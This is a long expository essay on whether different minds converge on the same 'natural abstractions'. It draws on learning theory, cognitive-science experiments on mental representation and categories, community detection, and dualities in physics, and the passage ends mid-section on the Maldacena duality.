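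More computation helps a weaker observer only if its data contain the information it needs. In a gas, no amount of computation makes up for imprecise measurements. An encrypted message still contains the original information, which an observer with enough computation could recover. Proteins are somewhere in between, because the sequence of a protein's building blocks largely determines its shape, but for decades biologists could not calculate the shape from the sequence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting most shapes accurately, which greatly increased the usable information in the sequences. Biologists still describe the predicted shapes in terms of helices and sheets, which Linus Pauling and his colleagues proposed in 1951.

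## How the cost of computing and learning shapes abstractions

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood compares two players of his pixel game that have the same goal, black pixels in the top half of the grid and white ones in the bottom half. One has ample memory and stores separate instructions for each of the 36 squares, such as "if the cursor is on the first square and that square is white, flip it". This player gets a perfect score without grouping squares. The other player's training penalises long programs, so it probably learns one rule for the top half and one for the bottom, which require the categories "top" and "bottom".

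On this board the second player saves little memory, since listing the colours of 36 squares takes only 36 bits. On a thousand-by-thousand board, the list takes a million bits, while the number of the row where the bottom half begins takes about ten. An observer therefore needs abstractions more as the world gets larger relative to its memory. But an observer with too little capacity can't form the abstraction. Harwood imagines a tarantula that sits through lectures on Bulgarian history and still has no concept of Bulgaria.

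### Whether cheapness depends on the machine

Wentworth agreed with Harwood that nothing compels a mind to use natural abstractions. A mind could reason about the lowest level directly, for example by simulating every particle, and get correct answers, but this would take exponential amounts of computation or training data. It could also use a simple summary that doesn't match the world, but its predictions would fail. He claims only that a mind must use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation and data. He said he would consider this refuted if systems that work under different constraints were all capable at a wide range of tasks and still didn't converge.

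A commenter pointed out that what is cheap for one agent could in theory be expensive for another. There is a clean mathematical example. Take successive powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 11. The exponents 1 to 10 give

2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1.

The category of numbers whose exponent is between 1 and 5 contains 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10. These look like an arbitrary selection, but anyone who can recover the exponents sees an unbroken range. If the 11 is replaced by a suitable prime hundreds of digits long, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the exponent (the discrete logarithm) in a feasible time, but a large quantum computer could do it quickly. *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning* (2020) shows that a quantum learner can learn any category of this kind from examples with 99% accuracy. If discrete logarithms are hard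 for ordinary computers, no learner running on one can do noticeably better than guessing in a feasible time.

According to *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners* (2023), the same proof approach doesn't seem to work with the standard version of that assumption, though a modified family of categories gives a similar result. Such assumptions now look less safe. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026), the blogger Zvi reports that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted official warnings to move to quantum-resistant encryption, though he doesn't think anyone has "cracked" current encryption.

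Nobody has found a category in nature that looks like this one. The example matters more for Wentworth's case, in which reasoning takes a lot of computation, because the computation needed to simulate every particle grows exponentially with the number of particles only on ordinary computers. On a large quantum computer, the computation needed to follow a group of interacting atoms would grow moderately with their number. But a one-tonne tree has nearly 10^29 atoms, so reasoning with the concept of a tree would take far less computation on either machine. When the difference is that large, the choice of hardware hardly matters. It matters more when two summaries take about the same amount of computation, or when a summary depends on a calculation that only some machines do well.

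### Planning a route through a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) reports a set of experiments that measured how people allocate their limited attention. Participants were asked to move a dot to a goal in 11-by-11 mazes, which all had the same central walls but had seven blue obstacles in different positions. Participants could see the whole maze, so they had the chance to include every obstacle in their plans.

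In the model, a planner picks a set c of obstacles to think about, finds the best plan π for a maze that contains only those, and then follows that plan in the real maze. The value of thinking about c is

value(c) = U(π) − |c|,

where U is essentially minus the number of steps the plan takes in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Suppose a plan that ignores one obstacle takes 14 steps and a plan that allows for it takes 11. Including the obstacle raises the value from −14 to −12, so it is worth a thought. An obstacle that doesn't affect the route costs one point and saves nothing.

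In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They tended to report high awareness of the obstacles the model included and low awareness of the rest. Because self-reported awareness is rather weak evidence, Ho and colleagues also tested memory, using mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best path. Participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to pick the real one. The model predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and participants mostly uncovered the ones the model included.

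Ho and colleagues used two control groups to check whether people simply remember what they look at or walk past. One group saw the same patterns while watching for a red dot, and the other followed breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still explained the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered. It also ranked first or second among eleven predictors on all nine measures. The others included distance from the path and by-products of an ordinary step-by-step search.

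*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same calculation to driving. An overtaking driver who thinks only about the car ahead may hit another in the passing lane, so both cars are worth representing.

This is good evidence that people with the same goal leave out much the same things. It is weaker evidence about where their concepts come from, because the experimenters had already divided the maze into separate blue blocks. Participants chose which blocks to think about and had no reason to divide the maze differently.

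The model also leaves out the computation needed to find the right simplification. Ho and colleagues computed its predictions by trying every set of obstacles, which for seven obstacles means solving 128 simplified mazes. That is far more work than solving the full maze once. They leave the question of how people find good simplifications to later work.

Human eyesight seems to be part of the answer. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the maze data and ran a new experiment. People were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of its nearest neighbours, whether or not it mattered to the route. Their reports came closer to the ideal when the important obstacles were mostly on the left or mostly on the right, but concentrating them at the top or bottom had no consistent effect. Some people consistently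 favoured one side across mazes, whichever side mattered.

The original model applies a one-point penalty for each obstacle, wherever it is. Two obstacles side by side probably take a person less effort to represent than two at opposite edges, but this would make no difference to a program that reads a list of coordinates. The differences were modest, however. Averaging the model's predictions over obstacles within three squares of one another improved the fit, and participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds anyway. The way people process information therefore made the simplified representation less precise but did not replace it.

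### Learners that stop at the first solution

Charlie Steiner, who also works on alignment, doubts that learners will find all the abstractions they could use. He calls a learner lazy if it searches only near the solutions it already has. Once a neural network has found one way to solve a problem, a second way doesn't improve its score, so training does little to produce one. The abstractions it learns then depend on where it started.

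Researchers call one version of this gradient starvation. Suppose nearly all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass. A network that learns to detect grass will soon label most of the photographs correctly. Under the usual loss, the pressure to change its answer on a photograph is 1 − p, where p is the probability it gives to the right label. This pressure falls from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.01 when p is 0.99, so after the network learns to detect grass, the pressure to learn the shape of a cow is about a fiftieth of what it was.

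Making a network explore more can help, but it may then forget an old method when it finds a better one. Steiner sees some benefit in laziness, since it saves effort and may keep a network away from strange solutions, but he expects both networks and people to miss a sizeable fraction of the abstractions that most agents would find useful. Some abstractions may be necessary for certain tasks, and training would reliably produce those. He suspects they are things like "discrete object" and nothing as specific as "human values".

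Wentworth replied that he means something between useful and vital. Natural abstractions should be the ones that distributed systems converge on under local selection pressures. Evolution and gradient training are both local because each improves an existing system through small changes. He accepts that local search can't reach every useful structure.

This answers Steiner's objection partly by definition, since an abstraction that local search always misses no longer counts as natural. Steiner's point about starting conditions still holds. If two networks start differently and settle on different solutions, local selection has produced both sets of abstractions, but the networks have not converged on either. Whether this happens often depends on which solutions local learning can reach.

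### Categories that gradient training cannot find

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, made a similar criticism of the whole research programme. Since the programme claims that all minds learn the same abstractions, she thinks it should study which abstractions minds can learn at all. She distinguishes sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, from computational complexity, the amount of computation needed to learn from them. The two can differ greatly, as they do for parity functions.

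Imagine a lamp and a panel of 50 switches. Ten of them work, and flipping any working switch turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on. The others do nothing. A learner sees random settings of the panel and whether the lamp is lit, and has to work out the rule. With the switches coded as +1 and −1, the lamp's state is the product of the working ones:

p(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · x₁₀,

if the first ten are the working ones. For two switches, this is the exclusive-or that defeats linear predictors.

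A little over 50 examples are usually enough to identify the ten working switches, because each example gives an equation and a computer can solve them together by Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. A learner that works from averages over many examples has a much harder task. Someone who knows nine of the ten working switches predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so no partial answer scores better than any other. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten switches from 50, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that methods limited to noisy averages can do little better than try them one by one.

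Gradient training mostly works from such averages. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that it fails for every large parity in a standard setting, where a network with one hidden layer starts from random weights and a little random noise is added at each training step. A network with only one more neuron than there are relevant inputs can compute the parity exactly, but at almost any starting point the gradient is exponentially small in the number of relevant inputs, so the noise outweighs it and the weights move at random. Earlier proofs had shown only that every such algorithm fails on some parity, which left open why networks fail even on the product of all the inputs.

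The barrier can be overcome. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that gradient training on small batches of examples can learn parities if someone sets the network's initial weights carefully, even without knowing which parity the network will have to learn. Shoshani and Shamir call the necessary design contrived, since it makes the network carry out general computations such as Gaussian elimination. A mind with that machinery built in would find the lamp's rule easy to learn, while an ordinary network trained on the same examples would find no pattern in the flashes.

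Noise removes most of this advantage. Gaussian elimination breaks down if some of the examples are wrong, and theorists believe that learning a parity from even slightly noisy examples is hard for any method. Since real observations are nearly always noisy, minds of both kinds would probably miss most large parities in nature. Observers who can act do better by flipping the switches one at a time and watching the lamp. They find the working switches in 50 flips, and repeating each flip a few times corrects for moderate noise. Whether a concept is learnable therefore also depends on whether the learner can experiment.

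### Learning in small steps

A commenter on John Wentworth's 2025 update offered an explanation for why networks do learn complicated things. Suppose a solution has 1,000 internal parts and is useless until all of them are in place. A local learner has to wander until it finds the right arrangement, which takes about e^(1000c) steps for some constant c. If each chunk of 50 parts already improves performance a little, the learner needs only about e^(50c) steps per chunk. With an illustrative value of c = 0.1, learning all twenty chunks separately takes about 3,000 steps, while finding the whole solution at once takes about 10^43. The commenter stressed that this was not a worked-out proof.

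A more exact version comes from Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*. They measure a target by its "leap", which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a learner has to take into account at once. For a target that depends on only a few of d inputs, they conjecture that training time grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is smaller than two. They proved a version of this for some targets and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, and ignoring smaller factors, the conjecture gives:

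| Target | Leap | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 10 thousand |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 1 million |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 100 million |

All three targets contain the same product of four inputs. The first has the longest formula, but it is the quickest to learn because each term helps in learning the next.

A teacher can supply the missing steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) discusses a chain of parities in which nearly every answer depends on three bits. If the teacher reveals one of the three, the learner faces a parity of two bits. By the paper's estimates, a sequence of length 10,000 would then need roughly 10,000 examples instead of about a million. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) describes a curriculum in which a model first writes out every intermediate result of a parity. Training then removes these results one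 at a time, to get the model to eventually give the answer directly.

The number of layers in a network also limits which steps it can compute. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study a target that adds up products of two inputs, then of four, then of eight, up to the product of all of them. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, and each product comes from multiplying two from the level below. A network with about one layer per level can learn the target efficiently when trained layer by layer. A network whose number of layers stays fixed as the number of inputs grows can't even approximate it, if its size and weights stay moderate and its neurons respond smoothly. These conditions matter because the target is a sum of parities, and Shoshani and Shamir's construction could compute each one in a single hidden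 layer with larger weights and neurons that respond abruptly. But ordinary training would be unlikely to find those weights.

The order in which a learner encounters problems can therefore affect which concepts it acquires. Two learners with the same hardware, goals and final examples may learn different concepts because one of them saw the intermediate cases first. A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the world usually supplies the intermediate cases, because anyone who learns to see will encounter edges before shapes and shapes before animals, and each step is useful by itself. This is plausible for vision but less so for concepts such as "mortgage", which people learn through a long sequence of lessons that their society happens to provide.

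Dependence on order is a bigger problem for the claim that minds converge independently than for the claim that they can understand each other. Finding the ten working switches may be infeasible for a network, but a list of them takes only about 33 bits, and anyone who has it can predict the lamp's state by counting.

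## Choosing a level of detail when many levels work

Observers who agree about an animal can still describe it at different levels of detail, as a beagle, a dog, a mammal or an animal. All of these categories support good predictions. Charlie Steiner argued in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (December 2022) that this abundance is a problem for alignment. People have many ways of talking about one another, and more than one of the concepts they use gets called "human values". For example, the term can mean what people choose, what they say they want, or what they would want after long reflection.

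If none of these concepts is a natural abstraction, an AI system may never form the one its designers mean. If one of them is, Steiner thinks nearly all of them probably are, and they may even form a continuum. The structure of the world would then supply most of the information needed to pick out the intended concept, but not almost all of it, so designers would have to choose their examples more carefully and judge the results more strictly.

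In principle, ten yes-or-no answers can single out one concept from 1,024 candidates, but only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Such questions are hard to find when the concepts are very similar, because they agree on nearly every case anyone would think to ask about. If two concepts differ on one case in a million, it takes about a million random examples to tell them apart.

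One published reply is that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural if efficient learners favour it more strongly and if it is simpler to specify within an efficient model of the world. AI systems should mostly use the highest-ranked concepts, so the many lower-ranked ones matter less. But the highest-ranked concept may be the wrong one. The reply tentatively suggests that the most natural concept of human values is something like a minimal summary of the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. A commenter objected that the system would then learn something other than what people wanted it to learn.

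Wentworth accepts that one person may have a single concept of snow and another may have several, and claims only that each of these concepts is unambiguous. A child who hears "dog" while looking at a beagle needs only a few examples to work out which level the word refers to. If people also call a poodle a dog, the word can't mean "beagle", and if they don't call a cat a dog, it can't mean "animal". This is a good answer if the levels are few and far apart.

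### Levels that stay best over a wide range

The bottleneck objective, which weighs the bits a summary stores against the bits of prediction it provides, can measure how far apart levels are. Suppose a forest has equal numbers of sugar maples, silver maples, white oaks and red oaks, and someone wants to predict a target Y, such as how a tree will look in autumn. Consider only deterministic summaries, which put each tree in exactly one group. The cost is then the entropy of the group label T, and the best summary minimises

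H(T) − β · I(T; Y).

Recording the genus (maple or oak) costs 1 bit. Suppose it provides 0.8 bits about Y. Recording the species as well costs another bit and provides only 0.1 bits more. A distinction is worth keeping when β times its gain exceeds its cost, so genus is worth keeping when β is above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and species when β is above 1 / 0.1 = 10. The scores are as follows (lower is better):

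| β | No distinction | Genus | Genus and species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| 9 | 0 | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| 12 | 0 | −8.6 | −8.8 |

Two observers could therefore differ by a factor of nearly eight in how much they value prediction over memory and still both use "maple" and "oak". If the maple and oak splits are equally informative, splitting only the maples into species takes half a bit more memory and improves prediction by 0.05 bits, so it becomes worthwhile only when an observer weights prediction 10 times as heavily as memory, the same threshold as for splitting both.

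Strouse and Schwab (2017), in *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, use such plateaus to decide how many groups a dataset contains. They plot the information each summary provides against its size in bits, where a plateau appears as a bend in the curve, and pick the summary with the sharpest bend. In the forest, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.1 at the genus level, a bend of about 33 degrees. This wouldn't work with the original bottleneck, which tends to use every available group whatever the value of β.

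They tested the method on four sets of points. With three evenly spaced clumps, the division into three had by far the sharpest bend. When two of the three clumps were much closer together, the number of groups depended on how much they blurred the points first. A blur of width 2 gave three groups, a width of 8 gave two, and at a width of 4 two and three groups were about equally good. Five unevenly spaced clumps gave between two and five groups, depending on the width. With a single round blob, no division stood out at any width.

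This is good evidence that data can have a discrete set of levels, and that the method doesn't find levels where there are none. But the width of the blur is a second setting that the observer has to choose. Two observers who chose different widths could each find a clear answer for the same five clumps, and their answers would differ.

If the gains shrink smoothly, the plateaus almost disappear. Suppose each extra bit provides 10% less than the one before, giving gains of 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.58 and so on. The distinctions become worthwhile at β = 1.25, 1.39, 1.54 and 1.71, so each level stays best only until β rises by about 11%. Two observers with slightly different needs will therefore usually choose different levels.

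In that example, we can work out the coarser summary from the finer one. This may not be possible with a blob. People's heights form a blob, and we can divide them into a shorter and a taller half or into three equal groups. But someone who knows only that a person is in the middle third can't tell which half that person is in. Steiner worries about this kind of continuum, and he seems to be right about quantities like height.

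The amount of data also matters. Strouse and Schwab mention a 2004 proposal by Susanne Still and William Bialek to base the number of groups on the sample size, since a small sample can't support fine distinctions. Someone who has seen ten trees has less reason to separate the species than someone who has seen ten thousand.

### Chairs, birds and bird experts

People do seem to favour one level. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, gave 200 students the names of objects at three levels of detail, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. The students had 90 seconds per name to write down every attribute they could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers counted the attributes that at least six of them listed:

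| Example | General | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 3 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Clothing, trousers, Levi's | 3 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Fish, trout, rainbow trout | 6 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 11 | 14.7 | 15.3 |

In the first three rows, moving from the general level to the middle one adds five to seven shared attributes, and the next step adds only one or two. This is the same pattern as in the forest. Rosch and colleagues call the middle level "basic" and explain it as a balance between making more properties predictable, which favors finer categories, and ignoring differences that don't matter to the organism, which favors coarser ones. Corter and Gluck (1992) likewise tried to connect the usefulness of categories with how efficiently they store information.

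The results for animals and plants were a surprise, because anthropologists had evidence that the natural level for living things was the genus, such as oak or maple. For these students, "tree", "fish" and "bird" already had most of the attributes, and more specific names added few.

Basic categories also fit the way people move their bodies. When people described the movements they make with objects, they listed about one movement in common for furniture, 11.7 for basic categories such as chairs, and 12.3 for narrower ones such as kitchen chairs. An animal that doesn't sit would have less reason to group chairs together.

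Rosch and colleagues asked whether the basic level depends on the world or on the people who describe it. Two people who listed the attributes of real objects produced almost the same lists as students who worked from names, so the result isn't only due to how people remember words. But a fish specialist might know enough about trout and salmon to treat them as basic.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this with 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, who all had at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices about the other's animals. In their own field, the experts listed almost as many new features for a species or breed as for "bird" or "dog". Asked to name pictures quickly, bird experts gave the species 74% of the time, and dog experts gave the breed 40% of the time. Outside their fields, the experts used such specific names only 21% of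 the time. They also pressed a key to confirm that a picture matched a word:

| | Specific word ("robin", "beagle") | Basic word ("bird", "dog") |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms |
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms |

Finer categories become easier for experts to use, but Tanaka and Taylor don't conclude that experts acquire a second basic level, because dogs still share a general shape that experts can see as well as anyone. The two kinds of expert probably differed because birdwatchers practise identifying species at a glance, while dog experts tend to handle one or two breeds. Culture can also shift the preferred level. The Tzeltal Maya of Mexico usually identify a plant as something like "oak" where an American student would say "tree", and their children learn these specific names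 first.

The forest calculation explains the experts well. If learning about trees raises the gain from species from 0.1 bits to 0.5, species become worth recording once β reaches 2 instead of 10. The expert need not value prediction more than the novice does, because the same label now lets the expert predict more. Expertise therefore changes which level is best without creating a new one between "robin" and "bird". This supports Wentworth's view that the levels are distinct and that observers choose among them, but the evidence is limited because field guides and kennel clubs had already given every expert the same list of species and breeds.

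### Methods that have a scale of their own

Sometimes the preferred level comes from the measure and has little to do with the data. Researchers who study networks often look for communities, groups whose members have more links with one another than with outsiders. A popular method chooses the division with the highest modularity,

Q = Σ [ l / L − (d / 2L)² ],

where the sum is over the groups, l is the number of links inside a group, d is the total number of links its members have (counting internal links twice), and L is the number of links in the whole network. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if the links were random and everyone kept the same number of them.

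Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that this measure can miss obvious groups. Imagine a ring of groups of five friends. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, and a single friendship connects each group to the next. Whether the method keeps the groups separate depends on how many there are:

| Groups in the ring | Links expected between neighbouring groups | Q, groups separate | Q, groups merged in pairs |
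|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 30 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |

In the larger ring, random linking would produce fewer than one link between two neighbouring groups, so the single real link counts as evidence that they belong together. The method merges the two groups because there are more strangers elsewhere, even though the friends within them haven't changed. Fortunato and Barthélemy found that in a network with L links, any community with fewer than about √(2L) internal links may be several smaller ones. The best division of a yeast gene network had 9 communities, but when they searched inside each of these, they found 57 in total. For the nervous system of a small worm, the number rose from 4 to 15.

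The right size can also depend on who is asking. *Identifying network communities with a high resolution* (2007) gives the example that the Secretary-General of the United Nations may see each country as a community, while a pupil may see each class in a school as one. *An Approach for Detecting Dynamic Communities in Social Networks* (2022) lists several modified measures, including "multiresolution" versions. A common one multiplies the second term of Q by an adjustable number γ, so the user has to choose the scale.

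But the plateau test works here too. In the ring of 30, the groups of five are the best division for every γ between about 1.4 and 30. Trying many values of γ shows that this division lasts and avoids the wrong answer that γ = 1 gives. Similarly, a mind with a single built-in measure could miss a real level, and two minds with different measures could disagree about a network with a clear structure. In real networks, communities vary greatly in size, so one value of γ may not suit them all.

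### Large regions and small ones

Defenders of natural latents have also proposed ranking levels by how much of the world each latent covers. The features cats share appear in every cat on Earth, while one cat's genome appears only in that cat's cells. Most observers will never meet that cat, so the latent for cats in general is more likely to matter to a given observer. Someone who lives with the cat has good reason to rank the two differently.

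A critic replied that a mouse cares less about the features cats share around the world than about avoiding the nearby cat every time. The exception for nearby things covers this case, but it makes the ranking depend on the observer's location and needs again. Concepts also can't be ranked only by how much of the world they cover, because "animal" covers more than "cat" and tells the mouse much less. The proposal seems most useful as a rough guide to which concepts strangers are likely to share.

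### Physics as a patchwork

In *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), Margot Stakenborg argues that physics has no single best level. Physicists use a collection of theories, each accurate at certain scales, and the limits that connect them are often singular, meaning that the theory at the limit differs in kind from the theories that approach it. The equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 illustrates this. When ε = 0.01, it has two solutions, about 0.99 and −101. As ε shrinks towards zero, the second solution goes to minus infinity, and when ε is exactly zero the equation has only one solution.

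One of Stakenborg's examples is gravity. In general relativity, one quantity, the metric, determines distances in both space and time. In the Newtonian limit, it splits into two separate structures that nobody can recombine into a single metric of the same kind. Another example is the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, called caustics, which form where the water's surface focuses light. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness there. The wave theory gives a finite brightness with fine fringes, but physicists still use the rays to understand where the lines fall. She concludes that a system that has learned one theory won't reach a neighbouring theory by small adjustments, and that more data from more scales may produce a patchwork of descriptions instead of a single shared one.

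This is a serious problem for anyone who expects all minds to converge on a single ontology, the set of things a mind uses to describe the world. It is less of a problem for Wentworth's hypothesis, which allows different summaries for different systems. A patchwork is itself a fairly discrete set of levels. Newton's mechanics works across an enormous range of scales, from dust grains to most planetary orbits. A physicist who uses relativity can still calculate what Newton's theory predicts and where it will fail.

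Stakenborg also argues that observers can learn only about scales at which they interact with the world. People have built instruments for very different scales, but she replies that they usually knew what to look for. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory predicted the Higgs boson. Her reply fits modern particle physics, but Herschel found infrared without any such prediction.

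The best evidence against Stakenborg comes from critical points, such as the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. Near these points, fluids and certain magnets follow the same numerical laws, although their parts have almost nothing in common. Physicists explain this by repeatedly averaging over small blocks of the system until most of the differences disappear. Stakenborg objects that someone has to decide how to form the blocks, and that some choices give different results. This is true, but an observer could average in many different ways and still find the same laws.

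## Different theories that predict the same things

Two observers can agree about every measurement and still disagree about what exists. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1975 that theories could make all the same predictions and still be incompatible. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem and ask when one mind can be sure of translating another's concepts. Physics has real examples, ranging from pairs in which a line of algebra turns one theory into the other to pairs that disagree even about how many dimensions space has.

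### Many potentials for one magnetic field

Physicists often calculate electric and magnetic fields from other quantities called potentials. A magnetic field comes from a vector potential A, an arrow at each point in space, and the strength of the field depends on how much these arrows circulate around the point. Suppose the field points straight up and has the same strength B everywhere. With x measured to the east and y to the north, both of these potentials give exactly that field:

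A = (0, Bx, 0) and A′ = (−By, 0, 0).

The arrows of the first point north and get longer towards the east. The arrows of the second point west and get longer towards the north. No experiment can show which is right, because we can turn the second into the first by adding the gradient of Bxy, and adding a gradient never changes the circulation. This is an example of gauge freedom, the freedom to change some quantities in a theory without changing anything observable.

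Two learners who study moving charges could therefore store different potentials and predict equally well. Two units east of the origin, one would store an arrow of length 2B and the other an arrow of length zero. Translating between the two potentials is easy because each learner can calculate the field.

Treating only the field as real leaves something out. In quantum mechanics, an electron's behaviour can depend on the sum of A around a closed loop even if the field is zero all along the loop. That sum is the same for every allowed choice of A, so the learners still agree about it. De Haro and Cinti (2025), in *Dualities in Physics*, point out that a theory can avoid arbitrary choices without eliminating the potentials, by keeping them all and counting those related by a gauge change as the same physical possibility.

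### Two forms of mechanics

Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics differ in their equations as well as their variables. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian is a function of position x and velocity v, and the Hamiltonian is a function of position and momentum p:

L = ½mv² − ½kx² and H = p²/2m + ½kx².

The Lagrangian rule is that the rate of change of ∂L/∂v equals ∂L/∂x. The Hamiltonian rules are dx/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂x. Both give the usual law that mass times acceleration equals −kx. Setting p = ∂L/∂v and H = pv − L translates the Lagrangian form into the Hamiltonian one.

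The difference looks trivial here because the momentum is just mv, but a particle with charge q in a magnetic field has momentum mv + qA, which depends on the gauge. Two physicists who agree about an electron's velocity can therefore assign it different momenta. Philosophers disagree about whether the two forms of mechanics are the same theory. Jill North argued in 2009 that they are not, because the Hamiltonian form attributes less structure to the world.

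Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, tested which form of mechanics neural networks learn. Each network learned a separate function for each physical system, plus a single rule, shared by all the systems, for calculating accelerations from that function. The rule could combine 172 terms, so it could express either form and many others. A network trained only on a mass on a spring predicted the motion accurately, but its rule used about 42 terms when one would have been enough. On standard textbook problems, networks tended to learn something close to either a full Hamiltonian or a full Lagrangian description. As the researchers added more complicated systems, the networks moved towards the Lagrangian one.

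So more varied data left fewer workable theories, which is what a defender of natural abstractions would expect. But the researchers gave the networks positions and velocities, which the Lagrangian equations use directly. The Hamiltonian equations use momenta, which can be awkward to find. In a double pendulum, for example, the momentum of each arm depends on the velocities of both. The choice of input variables probably influenced which theory won.

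### A magnet with two descriptions

A duality is an exact translation between two theories that look different but make the same predictions. In De Haro and Cinti's definition, it pairs each state of one theory with a state of the other, and each quantity with a quantity, while preserving the quantities' values and the laws of change.

The two-dimensional Ising model is a simple model of a magnet, and it has a duality that we can work out by hand. Each point of a square grid has a spin s, which is either +1 or −1. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(K s s′) multiplied over all neighbouring pairs, where K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. When K is large, the magnet is cold and most spins agree. When K is small, it is hot and the spins are disordered. Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier found in 1941 that every value of K has a partner K*, given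 by

sinh(2K) · sinh(2K*) = 1.

This follows from adding up the weights of all arrangements in two ways. For the cold magnet, draw a line between any two neighbours that disagree. The lines form closed loops around islands of reversed spins, and each unit of line multiplies the weight by e^(−2K*). For the hot magnet, rewrite the weight of each pair as cosh K · (1 + s s′ tanh K), multiply everything out and add up the results for all arrangements. Any term that contains some spin an odd number of times cancels, because that spin is +1 in half the arrangements and −1 in the other half. The surviving terms also correspond to closed loops, and each unit of line contributes tanh K. Apart from an overall factor and effects at the edges, the two sums are identical if

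e^(−2K*) = tanh K,

which rearranges to the formula above.

A cold magnet with K = 1 is therefore the partner of a hot one with K* ≈ 0.136, and K = 0.5 is paired with K* ≈ 0.386. The two values are equal when sinh(2K) = 1, at K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407. Kramers and Wannier reasoned that if the magnet changes abruptly between order and disorder at only one temperature, it must be the one where K = K*, since an abrupt change at any other temperature would also occur at its partner. Lars Onsager's exact solution confirmed this in 1944.

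### How a local change becomes a long one

The translation doesn't always turn a quantity at one place into a quantity at one place. A row of eight coins illustrates why:

H H H T T T T T

One observer records whether each coin shows heads or tails. Another records whether each pair of neighbours matches, which gives seven entries: yes, yes, no, yes, yes, yes, yes. Each entry depends on just two coins. But to change only the third entry, we have to turn over either the first three coins or all the others, so a small change in the second observer's description is a large change in the first's.

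*Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) gives the quantum version. In a row of quantum spins, neighbours interact with strength J and a sideways field of strength h acts on each spin. Describing the row by whether neighbouring spins match gives another row of the same kind with J and h swapped, apart from small differences at the ends. In both descriptions, variables interact only with their neighbours, but a single variable in one can correspond to a long string of variables in the other. In *Field Theoretic Aspects of Condensed Matter Physics* (2023), such a string creates a "kink" by flipping every spin on one side of a certain point.

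The same thing happens on the square grid. Whether two neighbouring spins agree translates into a function of two neighbouring dual spins. For spins a hundred steps apart, we can multiply together the hundred neighbouring pairs along a path between them, because every spin in between appears twice and cancels. Whether the two distant spins agree therefore translates into a string of a hundred links in the dual. We reverse the sign of the interaction on each of those links and measure the effect. *Kramers-Wannier duality from conformal defects* calls the result a disorder correlation, and it exactly equals the correlation between the original spins. Because any path between the same two ends gives the same answer, *Disorder Operators and their Descendants* (2016) argues that disorder quantities are local, even though they are defined using a string of links.

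Ferrari, Gupta and Iqbal (2024), in *Machine learning and optimization-based approaches to duality in statistical physics*, built a program that searches for a second model and a dictionary that together reproduce the correlations between nearby spins in an Ising magnet. The program's error is lowest for two answers, the original model and its dual, and the search rediscovered the dual with the right relation between the temperatures. So training a system only to predict these correlations would not favour the original spins over the dual description.

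### When the number of dimensions differs

Juan Maldacena conjectured a much stranger duality in 1997, between a theory of quantum gravity in anti-de Sitter space and a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. Anti-de Sitter space is curved, and its boundary has one fewer dimension than the space itself. If the conjecture is right, every fact about a falling object inside the space is also a fact about the boundary.

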